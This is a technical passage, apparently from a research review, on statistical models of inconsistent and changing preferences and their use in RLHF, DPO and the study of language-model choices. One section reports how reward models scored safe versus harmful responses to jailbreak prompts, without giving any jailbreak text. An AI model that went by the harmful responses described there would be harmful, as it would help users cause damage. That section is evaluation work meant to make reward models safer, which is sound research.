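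Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found a correlation of 0.66, but they averaged the correlations for individual dilemmas, while Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five. Averaging a person's answers removes much of the random error in them. Suppose someone approves of the sacrifice with a fixed probability of 0.8 in each of 32 dilemmas. Each time they take the test, they will usually approve in about 26, give or take two or three, even though their answers to any one dilemma will differ between two tests 32% of the time. Such averages are enough for a researcher who wants to know how willing people are in general to trade one life for several, but a system that has to choose between two particular patients needs the answer for that pair.

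## Choosing a statistical model of inconsistent choices

A person who gives the kidney to patient A in 60% of sessions might lean slightly towards A, switch between two firm rankings, or choose A only in certain circumstances. These explanations lead to different predictions about other patients. A researcher needs answers about several pairs of patients, a record of the circumstances, or the time each answer took to tell the explanations apart.

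### One ranking plus noise

The simplest model gives each option a single utility and lets only the gap between utilities matter:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = F(u_i - u_j)$$

F is any rising curve that equals one half when the gap is zero. The Bradley–Terry model is one example, and the Thurstone model is another if every option has the same variance. These models need little data. With 50 options, a researcher fixes one utility at zero and estimates only the other 49, and can skip many pairs as long as the remaining comparisons link all the options.

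The model fails when choices break a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Write $p_{ij}$ for the chance of choosing $i$ over $j$. If $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half, the rule requires

$$p_{ik} \geq \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk})$$

This follows because the gap between $i$ and $k$ is the sum of the other two gaps. In a Bradley–Terry model with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. If A beat C only 65% of the time, no choice of utilities or curve could fit all three numbers.

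People break this rule even when they are all trying to answer the same factual question. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes an experiment in which prison inmates in Michigan picked the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. When they compared the two equal rectangles, they picked each equally often, so strong transitivity requires them to pick the larger rectangle at least 85% of the time in both cases. They fell short because rectangles with different shapes are harder to compare, so the result can be explained without a second ranking of the areas.

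He and Natenzon argue for a weaker rule, moderate transitivity, which requires $p_{ik}$ to be higher than the smaller of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal. The weakest rule, weak transitivity, requires only that $p_{ik}$ be at least one half. Weaker rules fit more data but constrain predictions less for pairs nobody has asked about. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that strong transitivity is enough to estimate choice probabilities well from limited data, and that moderate and weak transitivity are not.

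A Thurstone model with a separate variance for each option can also break strong transitivity. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. Then A beats B 84% of the time, B beats C 63% of the time, and A beats C only 75% of the time. The mean utilities still rank the options A, B, C, but the agent evaluates C erratically, which pulls both of C's comparisons towards 50%. He and Natenzon show that Thurstone models always satisfy moderate transitivity. These models also never produce a cycle of majorities, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

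### Several rankings mixed together

Suppose an agent has three rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, and uses each a third of the time. A beats B in the first and third rankings, B beats C in the first and second, and C beats A in the second and third, so each of these results occurs two thirds of the time. Strong transitivity requires A to beat C at least two thirds of the time, but A does so only a third of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in 1785.

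A single Bradley–Terry ranking can't represent any of this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to many evenly spread comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each one wins. Here A wins 67% of its comparisons with B and 33% of those with C, an average of 50%, and B and C also average 50%. The model therefore gives all three the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, although the agent follows a strict ranking every time it answers.

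A mixture model gives each ranking $k$ a weight $\pi_k$ and its own utilities:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \sigma(u_{ik} - u_{jk})$$

A mixture with three equal weights and large utility gaps reproduces the two-thirds cycle, but mixtures can't reproduce every pattern of choices. Any strict ranking of three options agrees with either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If the choices come from a mixture of rankings, the three probabilities must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example that exceeds the upper limit. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time, then C beats A 40% of the time and the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2. A and C must then be especially hard to compare, like the rectangles with different shapes.

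Si also re-examined an experiment on snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. These choices break strong transitivity. Difficulty comparing chocolate with fruit could explain this, but so could a mixture of tastes, because the sum is 1.81. For example, 39% of people might always prefer the fruit snack to both chocolates, while most of the rest prefer KitKat to M&M's and M&M's to fruit. In both data sets Si analysed, mixed tastes explained the violations better than difficult comparisons did.

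Fitting a mixture of rankings takes much more data than fitting a single ranking. With 50 options, each extra ranking adds 49 utilities and a weight to estimate. The answers must also cover many overlapping pairs, because the results for one pair cannot distinguish a mixture from a weak preference. A record of which session each answer came from helps, because it shows which answers change together.

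### Seven language models and four tasks

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the choices of seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. They also decided which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, using characters from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on such dilemmas. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, using four wordings, showing each pair in both orders, and labelling the options with random letters.

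For each set of three items, listed in order of Borda count, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity. They averaged this shortfall over the set $T$ of all such triples:

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k) \in T} \max\big(\max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\; 0\big)$$

Sampling noise alone produces some shortfall. To see how much, they simulated 1,000 data sets in which the chance of choosing an item depended only on the gap in Borda count, using the increasing curve that best fitted the real answers. The real shortfall was significantly larger than in the simulations for nearly all combinations of model and task. It also remained when they analysed each wording and order separately, so mixing prompts can't explain it.

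They then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. Models sometimes refuse to choose, or state that they are picking at random, so each ranking $k$ also has a probability $\alpha_k$ of a coin flip:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\,\sigma(u_{ik} - u_{jk})\right]$$

For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the utility gap is 2, a single ranking gives a probability of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.88, or about 80%. The coin flips also cap this probability at 90%, however large the gap.

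To summarise the weights, Chawla and colleagues calculated an effective number of rankings, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k)$. It is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five rankings share it equally. The fits in italics converged poorly:

| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | *1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
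| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | *3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | *2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | *2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The highest estimates of the number of rankings are the least certain, because when Chawla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, it recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, especially if the rankings were similar.

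The human figure comes from three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest places children and pregnant women above executives and criminals, and has a correlation of 0.68 with Gemma 4's only ranking. The second places law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. The third is unrelated to Gemma 4's ranking. These choices came from many people, so the 26% could be a minority who always favour high-status people, or a way of judging that most people use some of the time. Only the second kind of explanation can apply to a language model with fixed parameters.

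To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the statistical models to four and predicted the fifth. The mixture usually matched or beat Bradley–Terry, with and without the coin flip. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. They attribute the small gains to there being nearly one ranking on those two tasks. But four of the seven models had more than two effective rankings of the cities, so that explanation doesn't fit well, and a high count doesn't guarantee better predictions.

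### Other explanations of the result

The test used by Chawla and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain the AI models' choices. Strong transitivity follows from a single ranking only when the noise has the same distribution for every option. They present the Thurstone model of Mazeika and colleagues as an example of what the test rules out, but that model gives each outcome its own variance and so can violate strong transitivity. They also did not include it when they compared statistical models on held-out pairs.

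Some of their findings look like differences in variance between options. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its main ranking. A Thurstone model could partly capture this by giving Denver a large variance. For 50 options, a Thurstone model has 98 free parameters and a mixture of five rankings has 254, so it would be useful to compare the two.

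Cycles of majorities would be stronger evidence against a single ranking, since separate variances can't produce them. Chawla and colleagues show one from GPT-OSS, which usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Fifty characters form 19,600 triples, so one cycle could arise by chance. Counting the cycles and comparing the total with the number expected by chance would test a single ranking better than the average shortfall does.

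The option labels could also cause violations of strong transitivity. The published algorithm draws two random letters for each pair once, before the wordings, orders and repeats. Within any one wording and order, a model biased towards the letter C over T would then favour the same option every time. Because the letters differ between pairs, this could produce violations even if the model had only one ranking. Drawing new letters for every question would remove the problem. But a letter bias can't explain the better predictions on held-out pairs, because the letters have no connection to the items.

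Mixed rankings cannot be the only cause of inconsistent choices. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had only one ranking, yet the choices still broke strong transitivity by more than sampling noise would explain. OLMo's choices about half-lives were one such case, with an average shortfall 7.7 percentage points above the level expected from noise, one of the largest in the study. A small model that knows little about isotopes might well choose by an option's letter rather than its content.

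Several rankings also don't have to mean several sets of values. Chawla and colleagues compare a language model to a parliament whose members vote for different coherent values, but the same method found multiple rankings of city populations, where the most likely explanation is confusion about particular cities. They acknowledge that the rankings have no independent validation, and that random errors shared between related items could look like separate rankings. They suggest checking whether a model's written reasoning differs when it seems to be using a different ranking. If vulnerability came up in the reasoning for one group of answers and social status in another, the claim that the rankings reflect different values would be much stronger.

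### Utilities that depend on context

If a researcher knows what was different when the answers changed, there is no need to infer hidden rankings. The utilities can depend on the context $c$ directly:

$$P(i \text{ over } j \mid c) = \sigma\big(u_i(c) - u_j(c)\big)$$

Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstone model for each writing task. Fitting a model for each context requires recording the context of every answer and collecting enough answers in each, so five contexts need about five times as many answers as one. The fitted models also don't predict choices in a new context.

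Options with measurable features make this cheaper. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, let the importance of each feature depend on the other options available. If $x_i$ lists the features of option $i$, and $\bar{x}_C$ is the average of those features over the available options $C$, then

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{\exp\big([\theta + A\bar{x}_C] \cdot x_i\big)}{\sum_{j \in C} \exp\big([\theta + A\bar{x}_C] \cdot x_j\big)}$$

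Here θ holds the ordinary weights, and the matrix $A$ determines how the average of one feature changes the weight on another. If every entry in $A$ is zero, the options have fixed utilities again.

In their example, a diner gives price a weight of −1 and gives speed and wine selection weights of 1 each. Two expensive restaurants both score 1 on price. Steak Deluxe scores 0 on speed and 1 on wine, while Château Caviar scores −3 on speed and 2 on wine. With fixed weights, the totals are 0 and −2, so the diner chooses Steak Deluxe 88% of the time. If each one-unit increase in the restaurants' average price instead lowers the weight on speed by 1 and raises the weight on wine by 1, the average price of 1 changes those weights to 0 and 2. The totals become 1 and 3, and the diner chooses Château Caviar 88% of the time.

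A model with $d$ features has $d^2 + d$ parameters, or 72 for the eight features of a kidney patient. The choices must also include sets of options with quite different averages. Forced choices between two options are a particular problem, because some context effects then look exactly like fixed utilities. With a single feature $x$, the gap between two options is

$$\left(\theta + a\,\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right)(x_i - x_j) = \left(\theta x_i + \frac{a x_i^2}{2}\right) - \left(\theta x_j + \frac{a x_j^2}{2}\right)$$

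The right-hand side is the difference between two fixed utilities, each following a curve. A researcher could interpret this as a context effect or as diminishing returns, and no number of pairs would distinguish the two. Larger sets of options, or at least two features, can distinguish them.

Tomlinson and Benson compared their model with one that has fixed weights and with one that mixes several groups of people. The table shows how poorly each fitted two data sets (the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better):

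| Choices | One set of weights | Several groups | Context effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative-fuel cars | 7,393 | 7,301 | 6,733 |
| New connections on a mathematics forum | 500,537 | 440,482 | 479,999 |

The two richer models add almost the same number of parameters, so the comparison is fair. Context effects explain much more of the car choices than differences between groups do. Both matter in the forum data, but differences between groups explain more of it.

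The context model also fitted significantly better than fixed weights for hotel bookings, sushi and all 13 social networks, but not for two smaller car surveys. Its predictions improved less consistently. Tomlinson and Benson measured the chosen option's position in the model's ranking, from 0 for first to 1 for last. The average fell from 0.294 to 0.266 for the alternative-fuel cars and from 0.386 to 0.380 for hotels, with no improvement for sushi. They also warn that these effects are correlations. People choose more expensive hotels when the search results have higher star ratings, but this may be because people who want an expensive hotel search in ways that bring up higher-rated ones.

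### When nobody recorded the context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who answered, what criterion they used, or what day it was. They study its effect on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train a chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

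In their example, high-school students rate a chatbot that gives advice about college. Some of its responses describe the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility because the information slightly annoys them, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Including the information then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But responses that include it win only 20% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry reward model gives them lower scores and the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

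Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of utilities for each response. In one version, a neural network takes a response's text as input and outputs a mean and a variance. The Thurstone formula with separate variances then gives the chance of preferring one response to another. Because the network uses the text, it can estimate a variance for responses that nobody has compared. A second, categorical version assigns a probability to each of several utility levels, so the distribution doesn't have to be normal.

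A single number then indicates how much of the variation the visible text explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average variance within a response}}$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a data set from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs and 0.53 for all pairs combined. The method therefore detected the conflict without any information about which criterion raters had used. The categorical version gave lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so $r^2$ is useful for comparing data sets when the same method is used for each, but no fixed threshold indicates hidden context.

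They also used the variances to make the reward model more cautious. They collected pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to do something harmful, such as explain how to cut down a stop sign. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its range penalises those on which the two criteria disagree:

| Reward model trained on all the pairs | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
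|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating the variance didn't make the reward model safer by itself. When responses were scored by the mean, both versions scored the harmful response higher more often than the standard model did. Only scoring by the bottom 1% brought the rate below the standard model's. A high variance also doesn't identify its cause, which could be disagreement between raters, one erratic rater, or instructions that changed halfway through. Because the method treats the utilities of two responses as independent, it can't show which ones rise and fall together, as a mixture of rankings can.

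### Response times

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison doesn't show how strong a preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how long people take to choose.

They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. Evidence accumulates at random around a steady drift $v$, which is the difference in utility between the two options. The person chooses A when the total reaches $b$ and B when it reaches $-b$. The chance of choosing A is $\sigma(2bv)$, the Bradley–Terry formula, and the average time taken is

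$$E[T] = \frac{b \tanh(bv)}{v}$$

A strong preference in either direction therefore produces a fast answer. With $b$ set to 1, two groups can make the same choices at very different speeds:

| | Everyone has a weak preference for A (v = 0.2) | 60% strongly prefer A (v = 3) and 40% strongly prefer B (v = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 60% | 60% |
| Average time (arbitrary units) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
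| Average preference for A | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Echenique and colleagues turn each answer into an estimate of $v$, counting very fast answers as strong preferences, and average these estimates. They prove that this average approaches the true average as the data grow, even if each person answers only once and nobody records who they are. They don't need to know the boundary $b$ in advance, because they can infer it from the fastest answers.

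They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. The target was the average of the weights that each person gave to money and delay, estimated from that person's own choices. Using up to 5,000 anonymous answers, the response-time method reached a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the target, compared with about 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley–Terry. The errors in direction were therefore about 4 and 6.5 degrees. The improvement was consistent, but Bradley–Terry was already close to the target.

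The same reasoning could help with one person's repeated answers. Someone who switches between two equally firm rankings should answer quickly whichever patient they pick. Boerstler and colleagues timed answers on the contested pair of kidney patients and found that people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. This is evidence against such switching and suggests weak preferences, but we can't tell from the averages whether some people had weak preferences all along or most people had them on some occasions.

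The method's main weakness is that it assumes everyone has the same boundary. A careful person with a high boundary answers slowly even when their preference is strong, so the method would underestimate how strong it is. Reading time causes a similar error unless the researcher allows for it. Echenique and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data and people's choices. A language model doesn't take longer to produce the letter "A" when two options are close, so its response time would not show how strong its preference is.

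### Which model to use

Good records can make a complicated model unnecessary. A researcher should note the wording, order, labels, session and task for every answer. If the answers are steady once these are held fixed, utilities that depend on context are enough. If they still vary, sets of three options can rule out some of the models:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | One ranking, equal noise | One ranking, separate variances | Several rankings | Utilities that depend on the pair |
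|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 88% | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 84% | 63% | 75% | No | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No | No | Possible | Possible |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | No | No | No | Possible |

The table gives true probabilities. With 20 answers per pair, each measured share has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so the researcher should look for a pattern across many triples. The last column never contains "No" because a context model with two suitable features can fit any three probabilities, so its failures show up only when it predicts new pairs.

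Before reporting a ranking, the researcher can check whether one exists. Failing to find cycles is only weak evidence of a ranking, since a small data set may not reveal them. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) instead tests whether the data can reject the hypothesis that the choices follow no ranking. Rejecting it is evidence for a ranking, though not for equal noise.

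The amount of data also limits the choice. Sixty answers from one kidney session are barely enough to estimate eight feature weights, and a second set of weights would add nine more parameters. One ranking plus noise is the sensible choice there, even if the person does switch between rankings. With thousands of answers, a researcher can fit all the models and compare their predictions on pairs left out entirely. Leaving out only some of the answers to each pair is too easy a test, because a flexible model can estimate that pair's percentage from the rest. The comparison should include a model with separate variances, which add one parameter per option and may make extra rankings unnecessary.

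A developer who only wants to predict choices can use whichever model does best on this test. Someone who claims that an agent has several sets of values also needs evidence beyond its choices. Such evidence could be that the rankings also predict which reasons the agent gives, or which of its answers change together within a session.

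## Modelling preferences that change over time

Drift in preferences shows only in the order of the answers. A Bradley–Terry or mixture model fits the answers equally well in any order, so it cannot detect drift.

### Drift or noise in twenty answers

Suppose a person says yes to 8 of 10 similar questions, then to 2 of the next 10. Randomly shuffling these answers would put at least eight of the ten yeses in the same half only 2.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation if the person was chosen in advance, but a more plausible one if this was the most striking case in a large study. Of 400 people who flipped a coin for every answer, about five would have a gap at least this large between their two halves. A researcher who looks at the answers before choosing where to split them will find even more such gaps.

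A real difference between the halves could also come from a passing mood. The researcher can check this by measuring how often answers disagree at different time gaps, as in the kidney study. If moods last for one session, answers from the same session disagree less often than answers from different sessions, but answers two weeks apart disagree no more often than answers two days apart. If preferences drift gradually, disagreement keeps rising with the gap. If the chance of a yes drops once, from 80% to 20%, two answers conflict 68% of the time when they come from opposite sides of the change and 32% of the time otherwise. A simpler test is to ask ten more times, since a person who has really changed should say yes about twice.

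### The cost of forgetting

To predict the next answer, the researcher can count all 20 answers equally, use only the latest ten, or give each answer slightly less weight than the one after it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the latest answer has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the oldest about 0.14. The weights of the latest ten answers add up to 6.51 and those of the first ten to 2.27. If the yeses are evenly spread within each half, the estimate is

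$$\frac{0.2 \times 6.51 + 0.8 \times 2.27}{6.51 + 2.27} \approx 0.36$$

Forgetting makes the estimate less precise for someone who has not changed. With weights $w_i$, the answers are worth only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

equally weighted ones, which is about 15 here instead of 20. The last column of the table shows the result for a person whose chance of saying yes is always 50%:

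| Method | Estimate for the person who went from 8 to 2 | Standard error for the unchanged person |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 20 equally | 50% | 11 points |
| Discount by 0.9 per answer | 36% | 13 points |
| Use only the latest ten | 20% | 16 points |

Discounting older answers loses more precision as answers accumulate. A discount of 0.9 is equivalent to using at most 19 equally weighted answers, so after 200 answers from the person whose preferences have not changed, the standard error is still about 11 points, compared with 3.5 if all answers count equally. The researcher could instead estimate when the change happened and discard all earlier answers. This works well for a sudden change, but if the answers are noisy, the researcher will often detect changes that never occurred.

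A researcher can choose the discount factor by predicting each answer from the earlier ones and keeping the factor that gives the best predictions. Twenty answers from one person are too few for this, so the researcher would have to choose one factor for many people. In the kidney study, where predictions became only a few points worse over later sessions, the best factor would probably be close to 1.

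### Discounting old comparisons in training

Both RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) assume that preferences stay the same, as Keswani and colleagues point out. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to data collected over a long period. They start from a Bradley–Terry model in which the utility $r$ of a response to prompt $x$ depends on the time $t$:

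$$P(a \text{ over } a' \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,a,t) - r(x,a',t)\big)$$

DPO has no separate reward model. It measures a response's utility by how much more likely the trained model $\pi$ is to produce it than the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ was. Non-stationary DPO keeps this and multiplies each comparison's contribution to the loss by a discount. If a person preferred $a_i$ to $a_i'$ at time $t_i$, and $T$ is the present, the loss is

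$$L = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma\left(\tau \log\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid x_i)} - \tau \log\frac{\pi(a_i' \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i' \mid x_i)}\right)$$

The constant τ controls how close the model must stay to the original. With γ at 1, this is ordinary DPO. With γ at 0.95, a comparison from 50 time steps before the latest one gets about 8% as much weight.

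Son and colleagues tested non-stationary DPO on Llama 2 7B with three kinds of simulated drift over 100 time steps. In the first, the preferred answers to opinion questions moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, while methods that ignored time were right about 55% of the time. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped ordinary DPO. In the second, one automated judge labelled the early comparisons and another labelled the later ones. In the third, the basis for the labels switched from helpfulness to safety. Non-stationary DPO's advantage reached about 20 percentage points when the two sets of preferences conflicted on most comparisons and the change came late.

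Son and colleagues found that their method did as well as ordinary DPO when preferences didn't drift. This is consistent with the loss of precision in the small example, because they had 10,000 comparisons. A discount of 0.95 leaves the equivalent of nearly 4,000, which was apparently enough. Twenty answers from one person leave much less room for such a loss.

Their mathematical guarantee also assumes a known limit on how far preferences move. If $\theta_t$ is the list of $d$ numbers that describes preferences at time $t$, the total distance it travels must not exceed a "variation budget" $B$:

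$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t \rVert \le B, \qquad \gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

Preferences may use up this budget in one jump or in many small steps. In a small eight-parameter simulation by Son and colleagues, the total distance is about 3.1, so the formula gives a discount of about 0.94. Four times that distance would lower the discount to about 0.87. The guarantee covers a simplified class of models. Halving its error bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences are fixed.

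Estimating $B$ from a set of answers requires separating drift from noise. In the helpfulness-to-safety test with a sudden change, Son and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating γ from the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know. However, in the small simulation, accuracy stayed above 80% for any discount between 0.5 and 0.97, so a rough guess may be enough when the drift is large.

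*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that adapts to changing preferences without retraining. It infers someone's current preferences from a few recent examples in its input, using response times as an extra clue.

### Forgetting only what has gone out of date

Discounting by age treats every old answer alike. But a user who starts to want longer replies probably cares as much as ever about accuracy, and most other users may not have changed at all. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, describe a system that forgets selectively. It chooses which of several responses to show a user and then sees the user's rating of that response only. It picks the response $k$ with the highest value of

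$$\mu_k + c\,\varepsilon_u s_k$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the predicted rating, $s_k$ is the uncertainty about it, $\varepsilon_u$ is a running average of recent prediction errors for user $u$, and $c$ is a constant. For a user whose ratings are predictable, the second term is close to zero and PEARL picks the response with the highest predicted rating. When its predictions start to fail, it tries responses whose ratings are less certain. If an error is larger than the user's running average, PEARL also raises $s_k$ for similar combinations of user and response and leaves it unchanged for others.

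The test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After initial training, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy inverted the ratings of some users, so that each one's favourite response became the worst. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 after ten rounds of learning:

| Share of users inverted | PEARL | PEARL without selective forgetting | Keeps learning, always picks the top prediction | Never updates | Random choice |
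|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.681 | – | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

Whether a system updates at all matters most. When the preferences of three quarters of users were inverted, a system that never updated did worse than choosing at random. Selective forgetting added 2.5 to 2.7 points when at least half of the users changed their preferences, and almost nothing when a quarter did.

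These results come from going through the same interactions ten times, which real users would not do. After a single pass, when a quarter of users had changed, PEARL was 1.3 points behind the system that always picked the top prediction. It was about level when half had changed and 4.7 points ahead when three quarters had. Selective forgetting also contributed little in a test where 75% of users changed gradually. PEARL finished at 0.641 with it and 0.639 without it.

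The inversion is also an odd test of the original idea because it reverses all of a user's preferences, including any preference for accuracy. It shows that the system can forget about some users and not others, but not that it can forget one of a user's preferences and keep the rest. The comparison also puts discounting at a disadvantage. With half of the users inverted, a discount factor of 0.99 per interaction scored 0.581, but each interaction with any of the 1,500 users counted towards the discount for all of them. Confidence based on any observation would therefore almost vanish within about 460 interactions, before most users had returned. Counting interactions separately for each user would make the comparison fairer.

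### How often preferences change

Both methods were tested on drift invented by researchers. For *HorizonBench*, a benchmark of AI assistants, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) measured how often real preferences change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences, such as food and attitudes to risk, in seven surveys. They also named something new they planned to do and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again two weeks later. For 17.5% of the 470 plans that were carried out or under way, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

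Some of those changes will be noise, since people also change their ratings when nothing has happened. The natural comparison is with people whose plans fell through. If their ratings changed nearly as often, the events would explain little of the change.

Li and colleagues used the figure to simulate 360 users, each with six months of conversations. In one case, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but the conversation about the new job doesn't mention the new preference. A language model then had to pick which of five replies suited the user best. All 25 models did worse on preferences that had changed, and their wrong answers matched the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the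 accuracy of two newer models by 11 to 22 points.

The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only the questions that five models got wrong without the conversations. It is also unclear how much a model should infer from an event such as a new job. By the study's own measure, more than four in five real events did not change people's preferences, so assuming the old preference still holds will usually be right. An assistant could ask the user instead, which the multiple-choice format doesn't allow.

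### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone's choices can also shift because they are learning about the options. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between options ("arms", as on a slot machine) whose average payoffs are unknown. In each round, the person suggests an option and a robot decides which one they get. The person experiences the payoff, but the robot sees only the suggestions and must infer from them what the person has enjoyed.

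If the person already knows what they like and only makes occasional errors, the robot can give them whatever they suggest most often. This can fail when the person is still learning what they like. Suppose a familiar café satisfies someone half the time, and a new one would satisfy them 70% of the time. If the first visit to the new café disappoints, which has a 30% chance of happening, someone who always goes where their average experience has been better will never return. A robot that follows their most frequent choice will then keep sending them to the familiar café, and more data will only make it more confident in that choice. The robot can avoid this by trying every option now and then, less and less often, and otherwise following the person's most frequent suggestion. Chan and colleagues prove that this eventually finds the best option, provided the person suggests the option with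 the best average so far more often than any other.

They also simulated people who used five different learning strategies to choose among four options over 50 rounds. In one strategy, the person usually picked the option with the best average payoff so far. A robot trained to assist that strategy raised the person's total payoff by 2.1, while a robot that assumed the person already knew what they liked lowered it by 4.0. This assumption made the robot worse than no help for four of the five strategies. Assuming the wrong learning strategy could also be harmful.

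The easiest person to help repeated a choice after a good outcome and switched at random after a bad one. This is a poor strategy for someone acting alone, but each choice the person suggests shows the robot whether the last payoff was good. With help, this person did almost as well as the best unassisted player. Answers that look erratic can therefore be very informative to someone who knows why they change.

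Chan and colleagues used no real participants and assumed that each option's payoffs stay the same. Their model is close to the discovered preference hypothesis, in which people have fixed preferences and learn to act on them. In a record of choices, this learning looks just like a change in preferences. Giving less weight to early answers makes sense in both cases, but only someone who is still learning needs the robot to suggest options they have stopped choosing.

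### When the system changes the preference

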